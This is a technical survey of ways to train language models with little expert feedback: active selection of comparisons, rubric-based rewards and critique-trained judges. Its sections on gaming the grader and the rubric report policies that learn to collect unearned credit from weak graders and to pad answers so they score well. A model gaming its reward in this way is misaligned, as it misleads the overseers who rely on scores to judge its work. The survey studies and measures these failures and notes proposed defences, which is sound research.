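Variance measures disagreement among the members of the ensemble, so it can miss errors they share. If all 100 members confidently make the same wrong prediction, the variance is close to zero and the expert is unlikely to see the pair that would correct them. Shared errors are more likely because the members are built on the same language model.

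### The affirmative nudge

After each batch of 64 choices, the algorithm updates the reward model and then uses it to train the policy. The reward model predicts the probability $p$ that the expert would prefer the first answer in a pair, and the policy update multiplies that answer's gradient by

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

The small positive constant $\epsilon$ is the affirmative nudge. Suppose the better of two answers has $p = 0.7$, so the worse one has 0.3. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2. With an illustrative $\epsilon$ of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15, so the update reinforces the better answer more than it discourages the worse one. If the answers are equally good, both signals are +0.05 instead of zero.

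Without the nudge, online training improved the policy for a while, and then the win rate collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to a version saved before it avoided the damage, but both gave a worse policy than the nudge did. The update also has a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a running average of its recent weights, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the collapse.

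Asghari and colleagues give no theory of why the nudge works. One plausible reason is that when training lowers a bad answer's probability, some of that probability may move to text worse than either answer. The policy samples each token of its candidate answers from only the five most probable. A small reward for every such answer is therefore a mild form of imitation, which favours likely tokens over unlikely ones.

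The policy learns from more pairs than the expert sees. For each prompt in the batch, the update uses the pair shown to the expert, plus the answers with the highest and lowest estimated rewards among the sixteen. It then uses the top two and bottom two answers for each of 64 further prompts, without any expert choices.

That comes to 2,048 rollouts for every 64 judgements, or about 640,000 rollouts for 20,000 comparisons. The offline method needs two answers for each of its 200,000 comparisons and roughly another 400,000 to train the policy, about 800,000 in all. The tenfold saving in judgements therefore didn't require more rollouts in this case, although the ensemble adds some compute.

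### Where the tenfold saving comes from

The tenfold figure is for the complete algorithm. Asghari and colleagues plot a separate curve for each of the four methods and conclude that online updating and the choice of pairs each bring enormous gains, but they don't quantify either gain separately.

Comparing the online and information-directed methods isolates the effect of the choice of pairs fairly well, because training is otherwise similar. The information-directed method also has a more complex reward head (the part that turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a number), but the researchers found that such a head didn't help the other methods.

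The comparison between offline and online training is harder to interpret because the methods differ in several ways. The online method updates more often, but it also adds the nudge, trains on the best and worst of sixteen answers instead of a random pair, and practises on extra prompts. It also depends on a reward model. The best version the researchers could build without one improved on offline training but fell well short of the full online method. A developer who only updated an ordinary reward model more often would probably not get the same gain. The headline comparison also provides little evidence about periodic retraining, which is identical to the offline method for its first 25,600 comparisons.

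The count of 20,000 also leaves out the judgements used for tuning. The researchers developed all four algorithms by trial and error and used 1,000 prompts to choose settings. Testing one more setting takes little effort with a simulated expert, but it would take 1,000 hours with a human expert who needs an hour per comparison.

### The thousandfold projection

To project beyond their data, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rate after $n$ comparisons:

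$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $a$ is the number of comparisons at which the curve passes 50%, and $b$ determines how fast the remaining distance to 100% shrinks. With $b = 0.1$, for example, ten times as many comparisons would leave 79% of that distance. The researchers fitted one curve to the offline method and another to the information-directed one, then read off how many comparisons the offline method would need to match the information-directed method's win rate.

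The experiment stopped at 200,000 comparisons. The projection is that a million comparisons under the new algorithm would match a billion under the old one, which requires extending the new algorithm's curve to five times the range of the data and the old algorithm's curve to 5,000 times.

Small errors in $b$ have a large effect when extrapolating this far. If 20,000 comparisons with the new algorithm match 200,000 with the offline one, and a million match a billion, then $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm. If the true ratio were 1.8, a million comparisons would match about 230 million, a 230-fold gain instead of a 1,000-fold one.

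The curve's shape is also doubtful, because it has both win rates approaching 100%. On a prompt such as the sentiment question, the starting model may already give the best possible answer, so even a perfect policy would win only half the time. If a tenth of the prompts were like this, no policy could win more than 95% of the time overall. If the offline curve levelled off below the new algorithm's win rate, no number of offline comparisons would match that rate, and the ratio would be undefined.

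The simulated expert also makes the problem easier by following the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as the reward models assume. Human preferences can depart from the formula, and more data doesn't remove the resulting errors. The same simulator supplied the win rates, so the experiment could not show whether the policy had learned the simulator's quirks at the expense of what people want.

The measured tenfold saving is still larger than the gains in earlier work on active exploration, which Asghari and colleagues put at two- to fivefold on a much narrower range of prompts.

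### Good questions and good training examples

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, obtained a saving of about sixfold without asking about the most uncertain pairs. For each prompt, they collected answers from 30 open-weight models and used a selection rule to pick two. A large language model then scored both answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. The researchers used the resulting pairs to train a reward model and, separately, a policy trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one without using a separate reward model.

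The table gives each rule's gain over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1. The policy's score is its average across four benchmarks and started at 0.506. The reward model's score comes from RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick out good answers, and started at 0.290. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

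| Rule for picking the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Largest gap in random draws (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Best and worst of all 30 (MaxMin) | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large Qwen model against small one (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

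InfoMax and DeltaUCB can choose different pairs from the same reward estimates. Suppose an ensemble estimates that the reward is between 4 and 6 for answer A, between 1 and 7 for B, and between 0 and 2 for C. InfoMax picks A and B because the chance that A wins could be anywhere from 5% to 99%. DeltaUCB picks B and C because B's reward might be as much as 7 higher than C's. If B is much better than C, the policy gets a clear contrast between a good answer and a bad one. A and B may both be good, in which case training the policy to avoid the loser teaches it little or even does harm.

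DeltaUCB and DRTS produced better policies with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. The reduction was much smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the benchmark scores from a full dataset built without active selection.

These results conflict less with those from Google DeepMind than they appear to, because the two studies used the compared pairs differently. Melikidze and colleagues trained the policy directly on the pairs that their judge compared, so each pair had to be both informative to compare and useful for training. Asghari and colleagues partly separated these roles. Their simulated expert compared the most uncertain pair to improve the reward model, and they then trained the policy on high- and low-scoring answers chosen by the reward model.

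DeltaQwen, in the last row of the table, uses no judgements. It assumes that a model with 32 billion weights writes better answers than one with 0.6 billion. It still gave the largest policy gain, mostly because of one benchmark, so a large contrast in quality seems to matter more on ordinary chat tasks than anything a judge adds. A developer can't rely on that assumption where expertise is scarce, because the larger model's legal memo may be more fluent without being better. DeltaQwen also did much worse than random selection at training reward models, and its advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced DPO with two similar methods.

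### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), however, found almost no benefit from choosing which answers to compare. The researchers trained four models of up to 7 billion weights with an online version of DPO. They selected the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implicit reward, which measures how much more probable an answer has become since the start of training. The judges ranged from a small classifier to GPT-5.

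Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of querying and updating took about 20 times as long. When each judgement takes an expert an hour, saving even a modest share of the judgements would justify the extra computing, but active selection did not save any here.

Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, keep its general accuracy. When the model was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.55 points on average under one judge, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, its accuracy barely changed. The difference between the two methods was far smaller for the stronger models.

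Oh and colleagues did not directly test the Google DeepMind method. They had no ensemble to distinguish ignorance about which answer is better from a true tie, and they chose pairs where the policy already strongly favored one answer. Their candidate answers also came from one small policy, while Melikidze and colleagues drew on 30 models. Selecting for large gaps can only help if the candidates include some, which may explain why a similar idea worked in one study and not in the other.

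The number of labels may also matter. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (Flores, Spinoso di-Piano et al., 2026) examines why active selection fails to beat random sampling on language generation tasks with 100 to 500 examples. Neither the informativeness nor the diversity of the training examples correlated with test performance. The order of the examples and their interaction with the pre-training data had more influence. Translation examples are not expert comparisons, but a few hundred judgements is a realistic number to collect from a scarce expert.

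### What theory guarantees

Theorists have tried to work out how many comparisons a good selection rule needs. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, consider a fixed set of answer pairs and require the reward model to predict the better answer in every pair. They describe a pair by a vector $z$ of $d$ features and assume the true reward gap is $z^\top\theta^*$, where $\theta^*$ is unknown. After some comparisons, each pair has an estimated gap and a confidence interval around it.

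Many earlier methods ask the expert to compare the pair of answers whose estimated gap in quality has the widest interval. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3, give or take 2, and another has 0.2, give or take 1. The first interval is wider, but it runs from 1 to 5, so the better answer is already clear. The second runs from −0.8 to 1.2, so either answer could be better. Zhao and Jun score each pair by the half-width of its interval minus the size of the estimate. The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.8, so the expert compares the second.

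The variance rule from Google DeepMind would lead to the same choice here, because it measures disagreement about probabilities, not rewards. If half the ensemble members estimate the first gap as 1 and half as 5, their predicted probabilities are 73% and 99%, with a variance of 0.017. For the second gap, estimates of −0.8 and 1.2 give probabilities of 31% and 77%, with a variance of 0.053.

Zhao and Jun measure the difficulty of a whole collection by

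$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{\lVert z \rVert^2_{H(\lambda,\theta^*)^{-1}}}{|z^\top \theta^*|^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of comparisons that each pair receives. The numerator measures how uncertain the estimate for pair $z$ remains under that allocation, with $H$ standing for the information that the comparisons provide. The denominator is the square of the true gap, so a gap half as large takes about four times as many comparisons to resolve. They prove that one of their algorithms needs a number of comparisons whose leading term grows in proportion to $\rho^*$, apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that no reliable method can improve on $\rho^*$ by more than a constant factor, which depends on how large the reward gaps can be.

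In the paper's clearest example, $d$ unrelated pairs all have a gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the nudge). The widest-interval method spreads its comparisons evenly and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ comparisons. The paper's simpler scoring rule drops each pair once its answer is clear and needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 comparisons against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

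However, half of those 200 comparisons go to one pair of almost equally good answers. A reward model that must rank every pair correctly has to determine which of the two is better, but a policy loses very little by writing the slightly worse one. Zhao and Jun leave open how a better reward model translates into a better policy.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse the policy directly and show that some "optimistic" algorithms, which encourage the policy to try answers whose rewards are uncertain but might be high, can get stuck. Suppose there are three possible answers, a good one with a reward of 1 and two bad ones with a reward of 0. If the algorithm has never sampled the good answer, its estimate of how the bad ones compare with it stays uncertain, so it keeps exploring the bad ones. Because it draws both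 answers in each comparison from the same policy, it keeps comparing the bad answers with each other, which never reduces that uncertainty.

The policy has at least a 16% chance of staying far from the best one for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. That is about 11,000 comparisons if $r_{\max}$ is ten times $\beta$, and over 240 million if it is twenty times $\beta$.

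Comparing new answers with those of a fixed reference model doesn't solve the problem either. If the reference model is poor, the new answer nearly always wins, so the expert's choice provides little information. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous version. In a simplified setting with no prompts and a limited set of answers, they prove that the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero without the exponential delay.

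The variance rule avoids part of this problem because it scores the comparison the expert will make. But it can only choose among sixteen answers from the current policy. If the policy never generates a good answer, the expert won't see one under any rule for choosing pairs.

Guarantees also exist for choosing comparisons in batches, which matters when several experts work at once. The method in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) draws a random reward function from those that fit the data so far, trains a policy on it, and compares that policy's behaviour with the previous policy's. A second version collects a batch of candidate comparisons and selects an informative subset, which people can judge in parallel. The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is reasonable for some robot tasks but a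 strong assumption for research plans.

### From simulated experts to people

In all three studies that trained a policy on selected comparisons, a model chose between the answers. Zhao and Jun came closer to testing with people by using Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They hid the recorded choices and revealed each one only when a selection rule selected that pair. Over 50 runs, their scoring rule produced more accurate reward models than random selection and four other active methods.

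They then had each reward model pick the best of eight answers to 1,000 new prompts, and two other reward models graded the picks. Their rule did better again, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. They trained only a simple scoring layer on top of a frozen language model and did not train a policy. Recorded data also can't show how people would respond to comparisons that an algorithm picks for them as it learns.

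Even if the tenfold saving held for human experts, 20,000 comparisons at an hour each would cost $2 million at $100 an hour and take ten people a year. Each batch of 64 also depends on the one before, so the work would take 313 consecutive rounds, or about eight working weeks with 64 experts on call. The offline method could send out all 200,000 comparisons at once, so it would finish sooner with more than about 640 experts, but at ten times the cost.

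Most projects have far fewer judgements to work with. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* made 1,530 pairwise choices, enough for 24 updates of the online algorithm. An ensemble needs data before its disagreements can be used to identify useful comparisons, and with so few updates, much of the expert feedback might be used up before the ensemble can select them well.

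## Writing expert judgement down as rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer. An expert writes one for each prompt, and a model checks every rollout against it. She can therefore do most of her work before training, whereas with comparisons she has to keep reading answers throughout training, even if an algorithm picks the comparisons well.

Suppose an expert writes rubrics for 1,000 prompts, and the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt on each of ten passes through the set. The rubrics are then used to score 1,000 × 16 × 10 = 160,000 answers. The clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* needed 17.7 minutes per rubric, so 1,000 rubrics would take 295 hours. If the expert scored every answer herself, at an hour each, she would need 160,000 hours. Even if each rubric took her ten hours to write, as one for a research plan might, she would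 need only a sixteenth of that time. A rubric also stays usable as the policy changes, because it is written for the prompt rather than for a particular answer. Scoring with rubrics does take extra compute, about 1.2 million model calls if each rubric has seven or eight criteria and each criterion is checked separately.

An earlier method, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), used even less expert time. It trained an assistant to be less harmful using a short list of general principles, without human labels of harmful answers. One motive was to let developers change the objective quickly, without collecting new labels. But the grader has to work out what a general principle requires in each case. "Include the relevant clinical facts" helps only a grader that already knows the facts, whereas a criterion written for one patient can state the correct dose.

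### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of prompt-specific criteria as a training reward. In its main experiments, language models wrote the rubrics instead of experts, with GPT-4o covering about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini about 20,000 science questions. Both models used a reference answer to each question in place of an expert's knowledge.

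A rubric had 7.5 criteria on average. The model that wrote it labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid), and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. In the explicit version of the method, a grader decides whether answer $\hat{y}$ to prompt $x$ meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

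Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An answer meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding the pitfall.

One published rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer is only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

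In an invented example, answer A quotes the patient's data, works through the formula and recommends the full 780 mEq without a warning. Answer B reads, in full, "Give about 150 mEq over four hours."

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No | No |
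| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | Half | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit (the 40 in the formula) | 0.3 | No | No |
| Pitfall: gives the full dose without mentioning the risk | 0.9 | Falls into it | Avoids it |

The weights add up to 5.3. A strict grader gives A no credit for the half-met criterion, so A scores 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 and B scores 1.9/5.3 = 0.36. A lenient grader gives credit for it, which raises A to 2.4/5.3 = 0.45. Training would then favour A, the answer with five times the recommended dose.

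The instructions for writing the medical rubrics define an essential criterion as one whose omission makes the answer invalid. A weighted sum does not enforce this, because an answer with a wrong dose can still score well by meeting enough lesser criteria. In the implicit version of the method, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10. The grader can treat the wrong dose as decisive, but nobody can see how it weighed the criteria. The implicit version did better overall.

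### How well the rewards worked

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt and using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They tested the medical policies on OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice exam. In the simplest baseline, the same grader scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The implicit method improved on this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, both relative gains. Applying the same four general criteria, such as accuracy and concision, to every prompt worked less well than using prompt-specific rubrics, which suggests that a short list of principles is too vague for this kind of work.

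A smaller experiment directly compared sources of guidance. The researchers trained the policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, which have rubrics written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others. All the rubric runs used the implicit method.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's mark, no guidance | 23.9% |
| Grader's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
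| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics that a model derived from reference answers worked about as well as physicians' rubrics. Experts still have to write or approve the reference answers, but developers can choose whether to ask them for answers or rubrics, and many professions already have large stocks of worked answers. Showing the grader the reference answer without a rubric achieved most of the gain, and turning that answer into a rubric added about four points.

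The exact weights mattered little. In another set of runs, removing the importance labels changed the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the HealthBench test, so a policy that had learned to exploit this grader's mistakes would score well on both. The GPQA-Diamond gain is better evidence of real improvement, because that exam has an answer key.

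### What physicians' criteria cost, and how far physicians agree

At 17.7 minutes each, HealthBench's 5,000 rubrics would have taken physicians about 1,475 hours to write. At $100 an hour, that would cost roughly $150,000. This rough estimate leaves out recruitment, review and checking the grader.

That checking produced 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They agreed on the other 77.5%, but they passed 77% of the answers, and two people passing answers at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time.

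OpenAI's model grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. The grader's macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 0.709 out of 1. A better grader could improve little on this measure because the physicians disagree about which verdicts are correct.

Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts (81.8%) depended on the particular case. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, for only 2.4%. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Clearer prompts might therefore reduce disagreement a little, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

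Physicians also disagreed most about borderline answers. This is a problem for GRPO, which compares a policy's answers to the same prompt. Those answers are often similar, and the criteria that separate them probably include many on which physicians would disagree.

### Gaming the grader

A grader can match physicians on ordinary answers and still fail once a policy trains against it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Rubrics as Rewards*, measured how often this happens. It tested two graders, GPT-4o-mini and the more accurate but more expensive GPT-OSS-120B, and used three stronger models from different companies to check their verdicts. On medical answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority 82.9% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 92.1%.

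Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly credited. They counted a credit as incorrect if all three panel models rejected it.

| Training grader | Incorrect new credits, medicine | Incorrect new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

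By the end of the runs graded by GPT-4o-mini, the policy was mostly learning to get credit it did not deserve. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of the gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the better grader was still improving. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion weights, exploited GPT-4o-mini in the same way.

In 36% of the 53,447 incorrect credits, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts, as in the bicarbonate example. In another 35%, the grader credited something that the answer did not state. In the rest, it accepted an answer that was on roughly the right topic but did not make the required point. An expert can prevent some of these mistakes by splitting each compound criterion into separate ones.

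Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting the panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer compares the probability the policy gives those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. The training grader's scores did not show when to stop. However, the check measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, which may itself describe a good answer poorly.

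### Gaming the rubric

A policy can also get worse while genuinely meeting the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy trained on medicine using the better grader with the model it started from. The panel of models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for concision.

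The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded inclusion. Criteria that rewarded the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. This weighting encourages a policy to write longer answers with more claims, and the number of incorrect claims rose along with the total. The imbalance was smaller in HealthBench's physician-written criteria, at 76.1% and 22.5%, so experts seem better than models at listing what to avoid. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, removing the model-written pitfalls made no difference to the score, perhaps because they did not cover the mistakes the policy made.

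The panel consisted of models, so this result does not show that physicians would prefer the starting model. The researchers also ran each configuration only once. Still, the same three models would probably not have reversed their preference so sharply if the rubrics had captured what those models judge to be good.

Even physicians cannot list every possible error. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted single medical errors into otherwise unchanged answers to questions from HealthBench and two other benchmarks. In 80.3% of their verdicts on a sample, clinicians judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. Yet the damaged answer often got the same rubric score as the original. The rubrics worked best when a criterion stated the fact in question, and worst when the rubric's writer had no reason to expect the error. For instance, the bicarbonate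 rubric would catch a wrong dose of bicarbonate, but not a dangerous suggestion about some other drug.

Developers have begun to look for defences against reward hacking, though none of the following methods adds criteria that the rubric's writers missed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that the policy cannot tailor its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) is meant to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a grader so that researchers can see when a policy starts to exploit them.

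### Can models write the rubrics instead?

Experts are still needed because models struggle to write good rubrics unaided. The strongest evidence comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. Seven models had to pick the better answer in each pair, first with rubrics they wrote themselves and then with rubrics written by people who had seen only the question. DeepSeek-v3.2 was right 57.8% of the time with its own rubrics and 84.9% with the human ones. All seven models did better with the human rubrics, by 22 to 28 percentage points.

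More compute did not close the gap. Gemini-3-Flash stayed at around 57% however many rubrics it generated, but reached 75.4% with two human-written criteria per question. An expert with little time could therefore help a lot by adding the two criteria she cares about most.

The models tended to miss what a person would notice first. One user asked what 120,000 would yield in savings over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required asking for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3%.

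These figures exaggerate the usual gap, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs in which the worse answer looked better or the reasoning was hard to judge. The models also wrote their rubrics without reference answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the best model-written rubrics drew on reference answers, which may explain why physicians' rubrics had no clear advantage there. On creative writing, *Writer-R1* (2026) reports that feedback based on model-written criteria improved drafts slightly more than feedback based on human-curated criteria for three versions of DeepSeek-V3, but not for another model.

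In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to training: whether improving an answer by a model's criteria also improves it by a physician's. They took GPT-5.6-Terra's answers to 105 HealthBench questions and had the same model edit each answer to meet every criterion in a generated rubric. With rubrics by Opus-5, the edited answers met a net 11% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had missed. Rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced no significant gain. However, edits that made an answer fail the generated criteria also made it fail 55–70% of the physicians' criteria it had previously met.

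Generated rubrics are therefore much better at detecting a bad answer than at showing how to improve a good one. This may explain why they helped in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, where a weak model with 7 billion weights still had the obvious points to learn. A strong model already covers those points and needs an expert for the rest. Skalnes and colleagues edited answers rather than training a policy, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

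### What experts cannot write down

Experts have trouble putting all of their judgement into a rubric because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell". A scientist may see at once that a research plan is too ambitious without being able to say how they can tell. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) notes that experienced teachers may apply unstated criteria alongside the official marking scheme, and that their marks vary even when the scheme is detailed.

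Trade-offs are especially easy to leave out of a rubric. Suppose a rubric asks for a plan to be both rigorous and cheap, and one plan is more rigorous while the other is cheaper. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that such a rubric does not determine a winner, even if the grader happens to pick the plan a person would have chosen. Better reasoning by the grader cannot supply the missing rule for weighing the two criteria. In one RubricBench case, both answers met every criterion, and the grader broke the tie using a consideration that was not in the rubric.

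The expert could often settle such a case easily if she saw the two answers. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that experts' decisions reflect knowledge they haven't stated, and that a language model can learn from those decisions and put the knowledge into words. A developer can apply the same idea during training by showing the expert some of the policy's latest answers and having a model rewrite the rubric from her critiques.

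## Training a substitute judge on expert critiques

When a model rewrites a rubric from an expert's critiques, her advice reaches the grader only through its prompt. A developer can also fine-tune the grader on the critiques, which changes its weights. Ye and Benton tested both ways of building a substitute judge, using the same loop:

1. The expert critiques and scores a batch of the policy's outputs, and the developer uses these judgements to build a proxy reward model.
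2. The policy trains against the proxy, which grades every rollout.
3. The developer stops training at the point of over-optimisation.
4. The expert judges a fresh batch from the current policy, the developer updates the proxy, and training resumes.

On short stories, a judge fine-tuned on critiques produced about 80% of the improvement from training directly on expert scores, with up to twenty times fewer expert judgements. Judges that had guidance only in their prompts produced at most 35%.

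The idea of refreshing a judge predates Ye and Benton's work. Anthropic's *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2022) describes updating reward models and policies weekly with fresh human feedback. Ye and Benton's contribution is to train the judge on written critiques and measure how many expert judgements this saves.

### Why a fixed judge stops working

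Measuring over-optimisation takes more labels than people can easily supply. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxies on its choices, optimised against each proxy, and tracked the score that the large model gave the results. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. The large model's score then followed

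$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Halving $\beta$ would double both the peak gain and the distance the policy can move before reaching it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

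Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus normally distributed noise of equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Such noise halves the gain but never turns it into a loss. The decline must have another cause, such as rare but very large errors, or systematic mistakes about kinds of answers that were rare in the proxy's training data.

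Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons made no difference. A KL penalty only made the policy stop changing sooner, much as ending training early would, and didn't raise the best score the large model gave at any divergence.

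Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. It finds that the formula has half the error of a simple quadratic fit. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that over-optimisation is worse when the proxy is trained on less data or noisier labels.

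Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The developer has $M$ comparisons, and the policy may diverge from its starting point by at most $K$. They prove that the average gain can't exceed

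$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so even a perfect judge can only pick the best of those $2pM$. The best of $n$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average, which grows slowly with $n$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 40%, and doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by 5%.

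Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-weight reward model as the simulated expert and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. This is stronger evidence that peak gain grows slowly with $M$ than that it follows $\sqrt{\log M}$ specifically. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer with the larger proxies. All these tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one.

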